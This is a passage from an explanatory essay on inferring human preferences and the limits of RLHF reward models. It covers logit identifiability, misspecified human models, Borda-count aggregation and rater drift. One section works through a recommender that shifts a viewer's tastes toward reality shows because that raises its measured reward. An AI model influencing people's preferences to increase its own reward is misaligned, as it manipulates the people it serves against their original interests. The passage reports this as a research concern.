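They prove that this works for any no-regret learner, and extend it to games with several players by sending each player signals as well. The observer learns only the differences in value between a player's actions, as with belief learners in Xie's analysis. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that money and utility add up, so if an extra dollar means less to a player as the payments grow, the observer will recover what tea is worth to her in dollars, not in utility.

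## What carries over to AI systems trained on human choices

Developers of language models usually find out what people want by paying them to compare answers. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). Developers first train the model on example answers. Raters then choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

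The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers the first of two answers, with scores r₁ and r₂, with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logit formula with two actions and λ set to 1, so several of the limits that economists found apply here too.

### Strong preferences and consistent choices

If raters prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, the preferred answer's score will be 2 higher. The same 88% could come from raters who see a big difference but read carelessly, or from raters who see a small difference and read with great care. More comparisons of this kind won't distinguish the two cases, and the unit of utility in a learning model has the same problem.

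A reward model can get trade-offs wrong when raters find some qualities easier to judge than others. Raters might pick the shorter of two equally good answers 88% of the time, because length is easy to see, but the safer of two pieces of medical advice only 73% of the time, because safety is hard to judge. The reward model would then give brevity 2 points and safety 1, although the raters may care far more about safety. Asking raters to choose between a short answer and a safe one would help, if they can tell which one is safe.

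Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so the scores show which answer raters prefer but not whether either answer is good. In Xie's models, the level of utility affects behaviour because most players treat successes and failures differently. A rater's choice between two answers side by side doesn't reveal that level.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

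In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the economists Pranjal Rawat and John Rust compare IRL with the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. The two fields developed separately but arrived at almost the same logit model. Economists attribute the randomness in choices to things the chooser knows and the researcher doesn't, while AI researchers usually assume people randomise. Either way, choices reveal only differences in long-run value. A researcher could take the logarithm of how often someone chooses each action, call that the person's reward, and fit their behaviour perfectly. But those rewards might be useless for predicting what the person would do if their actions had different consequences.

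One remedy is to fix the value of one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction that sets the value of quitting a story at zero. Suppose 73% of readers who reach the last episode read it, and 62% of those who reach the one before read that. With λ at 1, the last episode is worth 1. The chance to reach it is worth ln(e¹ + e⁰), or 1.31, which is more than 1 because a reader can still quit if something better comes up. The log odds of reading the earlier episode are 0.5, so the episode itself is worth 0.5 − 1.31, or about −0.8, and people put up with it to get to the ending. But if quitting is really worth 1, because readers have another good novel waiting, the last episode is worth 2, and the researcher can't tell this from the reading data.

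Researchers can identify a person's rewards up to a constant if they also watch her in a second setting where her actions have sufficiently different consequences. The opponent's switch from Right to Left was useful for a similar reason. When researchers already know the rewards, they can recover beliefs instead. For example, professional tennis players presumably want to win, and Rawat and Rust cite work that estimates their beliefs about different serves.

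The distinction between rewards and consequences matters in practice. When researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, a version trained to imitate an expert failed completely, while one trained with a method that separates the reward from the effects of movement learned to crawl.

These methods generally assume that people know the true odds they face. A reader who is still learning whether the author writes good endings doesn't know those odds, so the calculation above would misjudge how much she enjoys each episode. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work exists on inferring the rewards of people who aren't fully rational.

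### When the model of the person is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how bad the problem becomes without any assumptions about rationality. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions. If she always takes Bottom, at least three such pairs fit perfectly:

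| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Bottom | She takes what she wants most |
| Top | She takes what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She takes Bottom regardless |

More observations, even in other settings, won't help, because the same three explanations will fit them too. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes a couple of minus signs, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. A realistic account of a person is much more complicated than any of the three, since it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

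This is consistent with Xie's proof that choices can identify utility and learning together. Xie assumes that people prefer more money to less and that they learn by a rule of a certain general form. The first assumption rules out the person who takes what she wants least. Few people would object to that assumption, but an equally safe one about what people want from a conversation is harder to find.

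*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to get round the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way across many tasks. It adds further assumptions because someone who consistently pursues the opposite of what she wants also plans in the same way everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a related approach, which starts with a planner that is rational apart from random mistakes and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic mistakes.

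In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour can make rewards easier to infer if the observer knows the kind of irrationality involved. Wrongly assuming logit mistakes harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so she took a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. An observer who assumed logit mistakes would conclude that the distant reward wasn't much better.

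An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she couldn't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, such a mistake moves the robot's estimate towards the opposite of her true reward function. This error is especially likely with people who are still learning, because they often haven't tried the alternatives.

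*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions can vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof places the model's errors at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice. The paper also proves an upper bound that holds under a further condition, roughly that raising the reward for an action never makes a person less likely to take it. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the assumed and true choice probabilities, where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to rewards.

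This guarantee can be weak when choices are one-sided. For a logit choice between two options, c is the smallest value of P(1 − P) that the possible rewards allow. If the gap between the options can be up to 2, P is at most 88% and the multiplier 2/c is 19. If the gap can be up to 5, P can reach 99.3% and the multiplier is about 300. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, which included data from real people playing a moon-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. But they assume that the data would identify the true reward if the observer had the right model, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

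### What changing behaviour can add

Xie found, as did Giles and Chan, that changing behaviour can reveal preferences that settled behaviour does not, but only if the observer's model of the person is good enough. Giles and Chan gave the observer the learning parameters in advance, while Xie estimated them from a large experiment with known payoffs.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes the learner adjusts her behaviour in proportion to the expected improvement, at a known rate. The observer needs to know the rate because doubling all the rewards and halving the rate would leave her adjustments unchanged. We saw the same ambiguity in the public goods game, where a strong concern for fairness looked like slow learning.

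### One reward model for many raters

Wilcox's bias arose from fitting one set of parameters to people who differ, and developers often do the same when they fit one reward model to all their raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard RLHF then combines the raters' views by Borda count, a voting rule in which each answer scores points for every alternative it beats.

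Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare each pair equally often, A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4. C's total is only 0.4. The reward model will put B first, although most raters prefer A. That could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but the developers may not know they have made it. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

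Adding more raters with the same mix of views would not change the result. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. In experiments, this revealed hidden differences in the data and made chatbots significantly harder to trick into breaking their rules.

A wide range of scores may also mean that individual raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in two public data sets. In one, a person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, raters scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points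 apart.

The inconsistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that their inconsistency does not simply average out as noise. However, the scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

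### Raters who learn or get tired

If raters change as they work, a single reward model will average over those changes. Suppose fresh raters prefer a careful answer to an emotional one 60% of the time, tired raters prefer it 40% of the time, and half of the judgements come from each. The model will give both answers the same score, and collecting more judgements in the same proportions won't change that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test, and there seems to be little direct evidence for it. Most evidence that raters change as they work comes from other labelling tasks.

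Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. The second time, they took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and they kept, on average, only 65% of a technique's original labels. A language model given 30 of the later examples identified the techniques slightly better than one given earlier examples (an overlap score of 0.536 versus 0.521). The annotators also had a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice may not be the only cause of these changes.

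People can also get worse at a task. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identified 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session of 200 images. One person improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers were looking for such cases, so the number doesn't show how common they are. They could recognise the decline because the images had correct labels, but in a preference task it might look like a change of taste.

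People can label faster without labelling worse. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the typical time people spent labelling the sentiment of a tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. They also gave consecutive tweets the same label more often. But they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed on as on those they agreed on.

Some judgements are fairly stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later to rate the same pair again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Preferences may be less stable, at least when they are weak. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their choices after three days, and found low consistency when they had first called one answer "slightly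 better".

That result doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. If a person with fixed preferences picks the better answer 60% of the time, two independent choices between the same answers will agree only 52% of the time, compared with about 90% if she picks the better answer 95% of the time. To detect learning or fatigue, developers would have to repeat pairs at different points in a session and check whether choices shift in a particular direction.

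### When the system changes what people want

In the experiments on shaping, researchers could vary prices at random and observe how people's valuations moved with them. An AI system that recommends films or gives advice also influences people, but it may do so in whatever way earns the highest reward.

Suppose a viewer gets 6 points of enjoyment from an evening of documentaries and 4 from an evening of reality shows. After 30 evenings of reality shows, her tastes change, and she gets 9 points from reality shows and 3 from documentaries. Over 100 evenings, documentaries would give her 600 points. Reality shows would give her 750, with 120 from the first 30 evenings and 630 from the other 70. A recommender that maximises her total enjoyment, as she feels it each evening, will therefore change her tastes. Judged by her original tastes, the 100 evenings of reality shows would be worth only 400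 points.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical framework for such cases, in which the same event can have different values under a person's earlier and later reward functions. It shows that existing training methods may encourage questionable influence. It also compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should do and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

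Judging everything by the viewer's original tastes could protect her, but it would also stop the system from helping her discover something she likes. Perhaps she would always have loved reality shows and just hadn't seen enough of them. Her choices might then look exactly the same as if the system had changed her tastes. Economists have had trouble separating discovery from shaping even with random assignment, and a recommender that chooses what she sees has data much less suited to the task.

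### What the laboratory had that AI training lacks

The economists' positive results depend on conditions that are rare in AI training. Experimenters know the payoffs and everything a player has seen. With human raters, nobody knows how much a rater values a helpful answer, and according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF data usually leave out what raters saw earlier, how long they had been working and when they took breaks.

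Laboratory games also have only a few actions, which people repeat many times. Some AI applications are similar. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But almost every conversation with a language model is different. The bound that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for copying a learner's last action allows one extra unit of loss for each different situation, so it guarantees nothing if every situation is new.

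Comparing answers is simpler than playing a game in one respect, because a rater sees both options and has no opponent to predict. But she makes far fewer choices that bear on the same question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 judgements from 87 people, or about nine each, which is far too few to fit a learning model to one person.
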